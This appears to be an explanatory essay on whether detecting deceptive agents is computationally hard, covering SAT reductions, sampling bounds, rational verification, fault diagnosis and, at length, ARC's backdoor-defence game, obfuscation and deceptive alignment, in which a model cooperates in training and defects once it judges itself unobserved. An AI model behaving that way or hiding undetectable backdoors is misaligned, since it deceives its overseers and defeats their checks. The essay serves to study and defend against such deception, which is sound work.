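# Is Detecting Deception Computationally Hard? Complexity Results for Multi-Agent Settings

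## What it means for detecting deception to be hard

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers have applied it to identifying deceptive agents, such as machines in a network that send false reports about their neighbours, voters whose ballots do not match their preferences, and players who hide which side they are on. Some theorems show that detection is intractable by the usual standard, while others show that it is easy and that the deceiver has the hard problem. Each theorem applies to one specified model, which fixes what the agents can do and what evidence there is. There appears to be no theorem about deception in general. It is not obvious what one would look like, since a claim about running time needs an exactly described input, and deception in ordinary life has no such description.

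An *agent* in these models is anything that chooses actions or makes reports, such as a person, a program, a voter or a machine in a network. Its *type* is the set of facts about it that others cannot see directly, such as its goals or allegiance. A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. An *observer* is anyone who tries to tell deceptive agents from honest ones, such as a referee, an auditor or another player.

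A *deceptive strategy* is a way of acting or reporting that an agent chooses in order to make another agent believe something false. It need not include any false statements. *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) gives the example of a hustle, in which a player builds a record as a weak type while the stakes are low, then plays to his true strength once they rise.

### A formal definition

The words "chooses so that" and "believe" carry a lot of weight there, and both are contentious when the agent is a program. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define them by behaviour alone. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game that shows which chance events, decisions and payoffs depend on which others, and what each agent sees before it decides. In such a game an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ when three conditions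 hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

T believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently if it had known φ to be false. Similarly, S intends an outcome if that outcome was the reason for its choice, meaning that S would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it did.

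The paper's worked example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before choosing to attack or hold off. S earns 2 points if T holds off, and 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). T earns 1 point for attacking a weak S or holding off against a strong one. In one equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. Since both types defend, T can't infer S's type from a defence, so it holds off, which is the right choice with probability 0.9.

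When S is weak, it deceives T about the proposition "S is strong". T acts as though S were strong, but would have attacked if it had known S was weak. S defends to prevent that attack. Because S defends whether or not it is strong, its behaviour does not respond to the proposition, so by the behavioural test S does not believe it.

The definition excludes honest errors. A submarine that reports the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel may give its partner a false belief, but unintentionally. A tennis umpire who wrongly thinks a ball was in, and calls it in, intentionally causes a false belief, but he holds that belief himself.

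Some definitions of deception leave out intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt, Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) follows biologists who classify a signal by its effects. An untrue signal counts as deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller, and as an error if it does not. The paper takes this approach because it is difficult to ascribe intent to existing AI systems. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), defines deception as systematic misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

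The definition of deception affects complexity because it determines what the observer has to establish. Under the definition that requires intent, the observer has to establish, among other things, what S would have done in a game nobody played, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. The complexity theorems mostly avoid this difficulty because their models define an agent as deceptive if its report is false or if it follows a certain policy, regardless of its reasons.

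### P, NP and reductions

Theorists usually measure a task by the number of simple logical operations it takes (Mole 2025, *Computational Complexity*). They care about how that number grows with the length of the input, and they work mainly with *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions with a family of possible inputs. For example, "Is there a round trip through all these cities within this distance budget?" is a decision problem whose input is a table of distances and a budget.

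P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a road route connects two towns is in P, because an algorithm can mark the neighbours of one town, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds no new towns. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. The round-trip problem is in NP, because a tour within the budget proves a "yes" answer and can be checked by adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP.

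Gaspers, in *NP-completeness*, defines coNP as the class of problems whose complements are in NP, so every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short, checkable proof. For example, "Does every round trip exceed the budget?" is in coNP because a single trip within the budget proves the answer is "no".

The difference between NP and coNP matters for whether an observer can prove that an agent lies or that it is honest. Deciding whether the agent lies in some situation has the form of an NP problem, provided that an observer can check a lie efficiently once somebody points to it. Deciding whether the agent is honest in every situation has the coNP form. An accuser can point to a single lie, but there may be no short proof that an honest agent is honest. A record-setting tour of Sweden gives some idea of the gap. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts, Keld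 Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 Swedish places in March 2003, and anyone with the data could check its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

A *reduction* is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Suppose a tourist wants to visit every town on a map exactly once and return home, using only direct roads. We can assign a distance of 1 to each pair of towns with a direct road between them and 2 to every other pair, then ask whether a round trip can visit every town once without its total distance exceeding the number of towns. Such a trip exists exactly when the tourist's does, so a fast method for the distance problem would also solve the tourist's problem quickly. The distance problem is therefore at least as hard as the tourist's.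 Likewise, to show that a detection problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem *into* the detection problem, not the other way around.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. The round-trip decision problem is NP-complete. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, but it cannot be NP-complete because it is not a yes-or-no question.

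Proving that a problem is NP-hard shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Concluding that no efficient algorithm exists therefore requires assuming that P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe this, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, but nobody has published an accepted proof.

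Two announcements in the autumn of 2026 could be mistaken for refutations of P ≠ NP. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of setting on-off switches so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three switches. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a running time that grows more slowly than any true exponential in the number of switches, *n*. That would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It would not show that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, because a subexponential running time such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ still eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. In November three outside experts, Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, were organising an independent examination. If the claim holds up, proofs of NP-hardness remain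 valid, and only the sharper lower bounds that assume the hypothesis lose their support.

Both companies then announced proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Theorists have treated it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Proving VP ≠ VNP also leaves the original question open.

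NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance correctly, but typical instances may still be easy, and even a very large one may be solvable with enough effort, as the Swedish tour was. Conversely, a theoretical advance may not help in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an existing practical method for such problems.

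### When the evidence runs out

An observer with unlimited computation can still fail to detect deception if the evidence is insufficient. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the available evidence determines who is deceptive. In the war game, both types of S defend, so T learns nothing about S's type by watching S. T can only guess "strong" from the prior odds, and it will be wrong one time in ten however much computation it uses.

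Partial evidence sets a ceiling in the same way. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. The honest type shows a certain signal with probability 0.6 and the deceptive type with probability 0.4. An observer who gets one look should guess "honest" if the signal appears and "deceptive" if it does not. The probability of being right is

½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6,

where the first term covers honest agents who show the signal and the second covers deceptive agents who do not. Guessing the same type every time scores 50%, the reverse rule scores 40%, and a random mixture of rules can only score an average of their results. So 60% is the most that one observation allows, whatever the computing power.

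More independent looks at the same agent would help here. If the observer goes with the majority, accuracy rises to 64.8% after three looks and to about 98% after 101. If both types showed the signal equally often, no number of looks would raise accuracy above 50%.

In the opposite case, the evidence is complete but working out what it implies is hard. The printed digits of a Sudoku with exactly one solution determine every empty cell, yet filling in the cells can take a long time, and nobody has published an efficient general method for grids of arbitrary size. Similarly, cryptographers call two different sources of messages *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even though an observer with unlimited time might be able to.

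Sometimes deception is hard to detect because collecting the evidence takes a lot of time or other resources. Davis describes models of network defence in which the defender plants honeypots, decoy machines that lure attackers away from critical systems, and the attacker can probe a machine before deciding whether to strike. Probing eventually reveals what the machine is, so an attacker with unlimited resources probes every machine, and the defender can deceive him only if time matters. In complexity terms this detection problem is easy, since a thousand machines need only a thousand probes, but those probes may take too long for an attacker in a hurry.

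### Four different tasks

Davis's survey treats detecting deception, performing it and responding to it as separate subjects, and it found in 2016 that game theorists had done little on detection. The complexity results call for a slightly different division. "Detecting deception" can mean any of the first three tasks below, and people sometimes confuse it with the last:

1. Deciding whether a given agent could be lying. The observer has the agent's program, or some other description of its strategy, and asks whether there is any situation in which it would deceive.
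2. Finding all the liars. The observer has reports from many agents, often about one another, and must sort the whole group into honest and deceptive.
3. Choosing rules under which lying shows. Somebody settles the audits, the questions or the observer's own moves before the agents act.
4. Computing a good lie. The deceiver looks for the report or strategy that serves it best.

A proof that a good lie is hard to compute does not establish how hard the lie is to detect once someone has found it, though the proof may reassure the observer.

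The tasks can differ in difficulty within a single model. Suppose every message in an office passes between two people, and a lie is detected if either of them keeps a recorder. Once the recorders are in place, finding the liars they caught is quick, because it only requires playing back the recordings. A would-be liar who knows where the recorders are can also quickly work out whether he can lie undetected, since he only needs to have no recorder himself and find a correspondent without one. But deciding whether a given number of recorders can cover every pair of people who exchange messages is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, although checking a proposed placement takes only one pass through the list of pairs.

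## Searching an agent's program for a hidden lie

An observer who has an agent's complete program has all the possible evidence about what the agent will report. Even so, a short proof shows that deciding whether the program ever lies can be intractable.

### A lie as a satisfying assignment

Let the agent be a Boolean circuit, a program without loops that consists of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its input x is a string of n bits describing a situation, and its job is to report one true bit, t(x). This agent instead reports

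t(x) XOR f(x),

where f is a formula over the same bits and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If f(x) = 0, the report is true. If f(x) = 1, XOR flips the bit and the report is false. An agent counts as deceptive here if it reports falsely on at least one input, whatever its reasons.

The agent lies on some input exactly when some input makes f true. Deciding whether any input makes a formula true is the satisfiability problem, SAT, which is NP-complete. Turning a formula into an agent takes only a circuit for t and a few extra gates, so a fast method for deciding whether an agent ever lies would solve SAT quickly. If t is easy to compute, a lie is easy to confirm, because the observer can run the agent on the input and compare its answer with t. Deciding whether the agent ever lies is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether it is honest on every input is coNP-complete.

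Suppose an alarm reads three smoke sensors and should report 1 if at least two of them have gone off. Its condition for lying is

f = (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃).

| x₁x₂x₃ | Truth t | f | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
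| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The alarm hides a fire when the first and third sensors go off and the second stays silent.

If f gets a fifth condition, (x₂ OR NOT x₃), no input satisfies all five, so the new alarm is honest. Proving this takes an argument that covers all eight rows, and here a short one exists. The second and third conditions force x₃ to be 1. The fourth then forces x₂ to be 0, but the fifth forces it to be 1. Nobody knows a method that always finds such a short argument, and unless NP = coNP, some honest agents have no short proof of honesty. Checking every row always works, but a table for 60 sensors has about 10¹⁸ rows, which would take more than 36 years to check at a billion rows a second.

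In this example, the observer can read f, the exact condition under which the agent lies. The hard part is working out whether any situation meets that condition. A fast test for whether the agent ever lies could also be used to find a situation in which it does. The observer would set x₁ to 0, test whether the agent still lies in any remaining situation, and change x₁ to 1 if it doesn't. The observer would then do the same for each remaining bit, keeping the values already chosen.

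The reduction shows only worst-case hardness, and practical SAT solvers can handle many large formulas. It also assumes the observer can compute t(x), which is a strong assumption for most of a language model's statements.

### Looking for lies by sampling

An observer who can't read the program can still check its reports on random inputs. If the agent lies on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that N independent samples contain no lie is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when

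N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The observer needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a lie. For p = 0.001, the exact number is 2,995. For p = 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one lie per trillion inputs, the observer needs about 3.3 trillion samples, which would take 104 years at a thousand samples a second.

Sampling therefore finds frequent lies efficiently. If the fraction p of inputs that trigger a lie is at least one over some fixed power of n, sampling finds a lie in polynomial time without any access to the program. The hard cases in the SAT reduction are agents that lie extremely rarely. If only one n-bit input triggers a lie, then p = 2⁻ⁿ, and random sampling is slower than checking the inputs in order. For the three-sensor alarm, random sampling needs 23 samples to find the lie with 95% probability, while checking all eight inputs in order is certain to find it.

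Finding no lies in a sample doesn't prove that the agent never lies. After 2,995 true reports, the observer can be 95% confident that the agent lies on fewer than one input in a thousand, but that still allows almost a thousand lies in a million reports. The bound applies only to the kind of inputs the observer sampled. For example, a bookkeeping agent that lies only about very large transfers will pass any number of checks on small ones.

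### Is checking an error rate coNP-complete?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that even showing that lies are rare, rather than ruling out every lie, is intractable. According to its plain-language summary, checking whether an AI system's error rate is below any practical threshold, such as one in a million, is coNP-complete, and for powerful systems the check could take longer than the age of the universe.

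This classification would be odd, because comparing an error rate with a threshold is normally a counting problem. The standard example is MAJORITY-SAT, the problem of deciding whether at least half of all inputs make a formula true. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, credit Gill and Simon with proving in the 1970s that MAJORITY-SAT is complete for a class called PP, which contains both NP and coNP. Their proof is for formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are lists of conditions like the alarm's f. A single error can't settle a question of this kind, because it doesn't show that an agent errs on half of its inputs.

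Yao's proof addresses a different question, which is whether the system makes any errors at all. It takes a formula with m variables and constructs a system that behaves unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true on every input, and deciding that is coNP-complete. If the formula is false anywhere, the error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof works for thresholds below 2⁻ᵐ, where a single unsafe input exceeds the threshold. This is essentially the same argument as the SAT reduction above. The proof that the problem is in coNP has the same restriction, because it uses one unsafe input as evidence that the error rate is too high.

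A threshold of one in a million is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m, the number of input bits, is at most 19. A system with 19 input bits has 524,288 possible inputs, and a laptop could test them all. With 40 input bits, the same threshold allows 1,099,511 bad inputs, and the proof no longer applies. The proof covers a smaller range of thresholds as m grows, and 10⁻⁹ is outside that range when m exceeds 29. This contradicts Yao's claim that a tolerance such as 10⁻⁹ falls inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

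For larger systems, the difficulty of an exact comparison depends on how the program is written. Akmal and Williams proved that the comparison takes linear time if the threshold is a fixed fraction and each condition in the formula involves at most k variables, for some fixed k. This is partly because d conditions that have three variables each and share none of them all hold on only a fraction (7/8)^d of inputs. If the observer finds 104 such conditions, the formula is true on less than one input in a million. If no large set of this kind exists, every condition contains at least one variable from some small set, and the algorithm exploits that structure.

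Suppose an agent lies exactly when its input satisfies a 3-SAT formula. Deciding whether it lies on at least a millionth of its possible inputs takes linear time, but deciding whether it ever lies is NP-complete. The difficulty can also depend on whether the threshold is strict. When each clause has four literals, deciding whether *more than* half of the inputs satisfy the formula is NP-complete, while deciding whether *at least* half do is easy.

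An estimate of the error rate is often good enough in practice. If about three million random inputs produce no error, the observer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. Yao anticipates this reply and argues that capable systems seek out edge cases, so their average behaviour is little reassurance. This is a reasonable objection to sampling, but if it is right, the error rate is the wrong thing to measure. When an agent can choose when to lie, the observer has to rule out every lie, and that problem is coNP-complete.

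### When agents respond to one another

So far the agent has faced a fixed list of inputs, but in a system of several agents, whether one lies can depend on what the others do. A check that assumes the worst about the others may be too pessimistic. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose best strategy is to stay locked in a garage if every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger.

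Rational verification, set out by Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues in *Rational Verification* (2016), considers only behaviour that could arise in an equilibrium. Given a description of the agents, their goals and a property, the main decision problem, E-Nash, is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium produces a run of the system with that property. For example, the property could be that a supplier at some point reports a shortage while its warehouse is full. The problem is then to decide whether that lie is compatible with every agent pursuing its own goal as well as it can.

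The answer can take an extremely long time to compute. Researchers usually write goals and properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "next" and "until". Checking whether at least one run of a system has an LTL property takes polynomial memory. But E-Nash with LTL goals is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)), where p is a polynomial and n is the input size. Raising p(n) from 5 to 6 increases this bound from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this one doesn't depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, because a 2EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

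In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) looked for restrictions that would reduce the computation needed. One is to use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), whose statements have the form "if these events keep recurring, then those events keep recurring". Another is to give each agent a numerical payoff in every state and have it maximise its long-run average payoff.

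| Agents' goals | Property | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete (polynomial memory) |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |

GR(1) can't directly express "the supplier lies at least once", because it only describes what happens infinitely often. An observer could get around this by adding a flag to the system's states that switches on at the first false report and stays on, then checking whether the flag is on infinitely often.

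The GR(1) algorithms rely on punishment. A run in which the supplier lies can come from an equilibrium if, at every step, any change of action by an agent whose goal fails on that run would lead to a state from which the other agents can block that goal for good. The observer therefore only has to work out the states where such punishment is possible and then look for a run that contains the lie and meets this condition, rather than search through all combinations of strategies.

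Knowing every agent's strategy may not make the problem easy either. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) proves that, in games with chance events and a time limit, checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Polynomial memory is enough to check for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though this notion is stricter and requires the strategies to remain in equilibrium after every possible history.

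The results in the table all assume that every agent can see the full state of the system. This seriously limits their use for studying deception, which usually depends on one agent knowing something that another doesn't. Gutierrez and colleagues report that with imperfect information the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance, however long it runs.

### Programs that no efficient test can tell apart

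Even if a problem is NP-hard, its hard cases may be rare. Cryptography provides a stronger kind of hardness, in which the observer fails on almost every program from a certain source.

Imagine two factories, one producing honest programs at random and the other producing deceptive ones. A test reads a program and outputs 0 or 1. For the two sources to be computationally indistinguishable, every polynomial-time test A must have only a negligible advantage, which means that

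|P(A outputs 1 on an honest program) − P(A outputs 1 on a deceptive program)|

shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, where n is a security parameter such as the length of a secret key.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* reports that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain tampering that no efficient inspection can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* reports that, also under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have no efficient filter that separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

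### A game between an attacker and a defender

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies whether an observer can do better by checking a program while it runs. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model this question as a game about *backdoors*, which are changes that make a program behave differently on a secret trigger input. The players choose from a fixed class of functions that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1.

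1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but the probability that it disagrees with f on a random input can be at most ε.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger x*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

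Guessing wins half the time. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must not be allowed to choose the trigger. Otherwise it could take any two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger, since otherwise it could start with a strange function and make it look normal. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who already knew x* could let f output 1 on x* and let f* output 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would then see a function that outputs 1 on one input, along with an unrelated random input.

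#### What an unlimited defender can do

The answer for a defender with unlimited computation depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a function for every pattern of 0s and 1s on that set, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, functions that output 1 on every number above some cutoff and 0 otherwise can label any single number 0 or 1, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. The class of all functions on n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

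If d is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, for instance, the failure rate is around one in a thousand, up to that constant.

An example shows why defence fails when ε is larger. If the class shatters 1,000 equally likely inputs and f labels them at random, an attacker with ε = 1/1,000 can flip the trigger's label and leave the rest alone. The result is another random labelling in the class, so nothing about it looks suspicious.

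When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning and voting:

- Collect about 1/(5ε) random inputs, along with the given function's answers to them. The probability that this sample includes any input where f* differs from f is at most about 1/5.
- Use the sample to predict the answer on the input under suspicion.
- Repeat this many times with new samples and take a majority vote.
- Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

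The samples mostly miss the places where the attacker made changes, so the vote approximates the original function's output. Christiano and colleagues give a second method that works almost as well. It averages the outputs of many functions close to the one received, so an isolated oddity has little effect on the average.

#### What an efficient defender can do

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can use a faster algorithm if one exists for the class. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples of that function. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, by the same voting method.

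The converse fails, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random table. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ functions that take their values from this table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible f* to choose. They call the example "somewhat contrived" and extend it to a class where the attacker always has a permissible f*. The defender can still detect f* by checking whether the function treats the given input as a special case.

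Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output, and the defender only has to count the bits read. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. Let a and b be the numbers of bits that f and f* read on the trigger. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all those bits. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the trees must read 20 or more bits. In the original tree, each leaf at depth 20 or deeper receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, so a random input reaches one of these leaves less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore raise the alarm when the tree reads 20 or more bits and be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, whether the tree is f or f*. The check takes no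 more computation than running the tree once.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits. An attacker can make f and f* differ on the trigger alone, and a polynomial-time defender will do only negligibly better than guessing. The defender fails because the attacker can use *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its structure reveals nothing useful.

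This failure comes only from the defender's limited computing time. If every circuit in the class can be described in R bits, the class has at most 2^R functions and its VC dimension d is at most R. For 100-bit inputs and circuits with million-bit descriptions, dε is at most 10⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻²³, so a defender with unlimited time would almost never lose.

Boolean formulas fall between trees and circuits, and whether they are efficiently defendable is an open question. One idea is to look for gates that receive a pattern of inputs that almost never occurs on random data. Thomas Read found an obstacle to this by constructing two formulas that disagree on only one input, even though every pattern occurs at every gate of the altered formula at least one time in eight on random data. Rewriting the altered formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never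 active, so a defence might work by simplifying the formula first.

### Why checking at run time can be easier

Inspecting a program in advance means searching 2ⁿ inputs for one that triggers a lie. At run time, the observer already has the input. This makes detection trivial in the XOR example, since the observer computes t(x) and compares it with the report. Detection remains somewhat difficult in the backdoor game because the observer doesn't know what the honest answer would have been and has to infer it from the suspect program. But run-time checking requires the observer to check every input and be able to stop the agent before its report does harm.

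Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system cooperates in training but stops once it sees signs that training is over. Here f is a cooperative system, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is a situation in which f* stops cooperating. ARC argues that the statistical condition for defence probably holds, because if the two systems disagreed much more often than 1/d, training would encounter the bad behaviour and remove it.

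The analogy is weakest where it assumes a random trigger. A deceptive system's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about when defection is safe, which need not resemble a random draw. More fundamentally, learning and voting might also fail because a new model trained on the old one's answers could become deceptive in the same way. ARC is more hopeful about methods like the decision-tree check, which look at how a program reached its answer. Such a method wouldn't need the trigger to be random if it could recognise the reasoning by which a system concludes that it is no longer in training.

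An observer of a real AI system may also have a record of how it was trained, which the game leaves out. In the proof that circuits are indefensible, the attacker uses a secret key that would let a defender find the trigger easily. ARC suggests that training records might help a defender in a similar way, but nobody has yet proved a version of the result in which they do.

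## Finding liars from what agents say about one another

An observer who can't inspect the agents' programs may still be able to compare what the agents report about each other. The standard model for this comes from computer engineering. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) wanted large computers to find their own broken parts. They divided a machine into units that test one another, and asked when the test results would identify the broken units, given that a broken unit may report wrong results about the others.

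### The testing model

Engineers call this the PMC model, after the three authors' initials. It works as follows:

1. Each agent tests certain others, and the observer knows who tests whom.
2. Every test produces a report. The tester either vouches for the other agent or accuses it of being faulty.
3. A sound agent's reports are always correct.
4. A faulty agent may report anything, whatever the true state of the agent it tests.

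In this section, "liar" means a faulty agent and "honest agent" means a sound one. Some or all of a liar's reports may be true, and its motives don't matter.

Preparata and his co-authors had broken circuits in mind, but the fourth rule also covers liars who coordinate. Because a faulty agent may report anything, the possible reports include any that a group of liars could agree on after studying the network. A method that works for every possible pattern of reports therefore works against such a group too.

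The third rule, that an honest agent must recognise every liar it tests, is more of a problem for the study of deception. This is plausible for a broken adder, which will fail a well-chosen sum, but much less so for an agent that behaves well whenever someone is testing it. An agent with a backdoor would pass the test, and an honest tester would then vouch for it, which the model doesn't allow.

A set of liars is *consistent* with the reports if every report from an agent outside the set is true. This amounts to two conditions:

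- If one agent accuses another, at least one of the two is a liar.
- If an agent vouches for a liar, it is a liar too.

Labeling every agent a liar always satisfies both conditions, so the observer cannot prove from the reports alone that any agent is honest. The observer needs a further assumption, usually that there are few liars.

### Why finding the smallest set of liars is hard

Suppose that each linked pair of agents in any given network accuse each other. Nobody vouches for anybody, so only the condition on accusations applies. A set of liars is then consistent exactly when it contains at least one agent from every linked pair. Such a set is a vertex cover, which is also what the recorders had to form in the earlier office example. A fast method for deciding whether t liars could explain the reports would therefore solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

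The decision problem is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and an observer can check a proposed set of liars in one pass through the reports. Finding the smallest consistent set is also NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis* (Fujiwara and Kinoshita, 1978) credits the hardness result to *On Models for Diagnosable Systems and Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis* (Maheshwari and Hakimi, 1976).

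The link to vertex covers also holds when some agents vouch for others. Suppose A vouches for B, and B accuses C. If A is honest, then B is too, and C is a liar. So A and C can't both be honest, even though neither has said anything about the other. After setting aside any agent whose honesty would lead to a contradiction, the observer can draw a new graph that links every pair of agents who can't both be honest. The smallest consistent sets of liars are exactly the smallest vertex covers of this graph, as *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal, 1994) explains.

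Fujiwara and Kinoshita look for the smallest set of liars because they consider it the most likely. This makes sense if faults are rare and independent. If each agent has a 10% chance of being faulty, every extra liar makes an explanation nine times less likely before the observer considers the reports. The argument is much weaker for conspirators, since one liar may have recruited the others.

### Questions that become easy without a limit

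Fujiwara and Kinoshita studied several questions that an observer might ask about a set of reports. They found that five of them are hard when the observer assumes at most t liars. They called these problems "polynomially complete", meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm exists if and only if P = NP. The table gives the corresponding modern classes and the difficulty of each question when the number of liars is unlimited.

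| Question | At most t liars | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a consistent set of liars? | NP-complete | Always yes |
| Could agent u be honest? | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Must agent u be a liar? | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Which agents must be liars? | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Who is one agent that must be a liar, if there is any? | NP-hard | Polynomial time |

Without a limit, the observer can check whether u could be honest by assuming that it is. Everyone u vouches for must then be honest, as must everyone they vouch for, and so on. If any member of this group accuses another, u is a liar. Otherwise u could be honest, because the reports are consistent if everyone outside the group is a liar.

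Fujiwara and Kinoshita reach the same result through 2-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most two variables. Unlike 3-SAT, it has a polynomial-time algorithm. Each accusation or endorsement restricts only two agents, so the reports form a 2-SAT problem. A limit on the total number of liars involves all the agents, so it doesn't fit this form.

A fast method for naming a single certain liar would also give a fast method for naming all of them. When the observer finds a certain liar, everyone who vouches for it is also a liar, and so is everyone who vouches for them. The observer can remove this group, reduce t by the number removed, and repeat the search on the remaining agents.

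How hard the problems are also depends on the network. Fujiwara and Kinoshita solved all five in linear time for a one-way ring, in which each agent tests only the next one. An unbroken run of m accusations requires at least m/2 liars, rounded up, and the minimum for the whole ring is the sum of the minimums for its runs. If a ring of ten agents has one run of three accusations and another of two, with endorsements everywhere else, the smallest consistent set has 2 + 1 = 3 liars.

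### Five agents who all accuse their neighbours

Suppose five agents, A to E, sit in a ring, and each accuses both of its neighbours. Two neighbours can't both be honest, so at most two of the five agents are honest and at least three are liars. There are five ways to choose two agents who don't sit next to each other:

| Honest | Liars |
|---|---|
| A, C | B, D, E |
| A, D | B, C, E |
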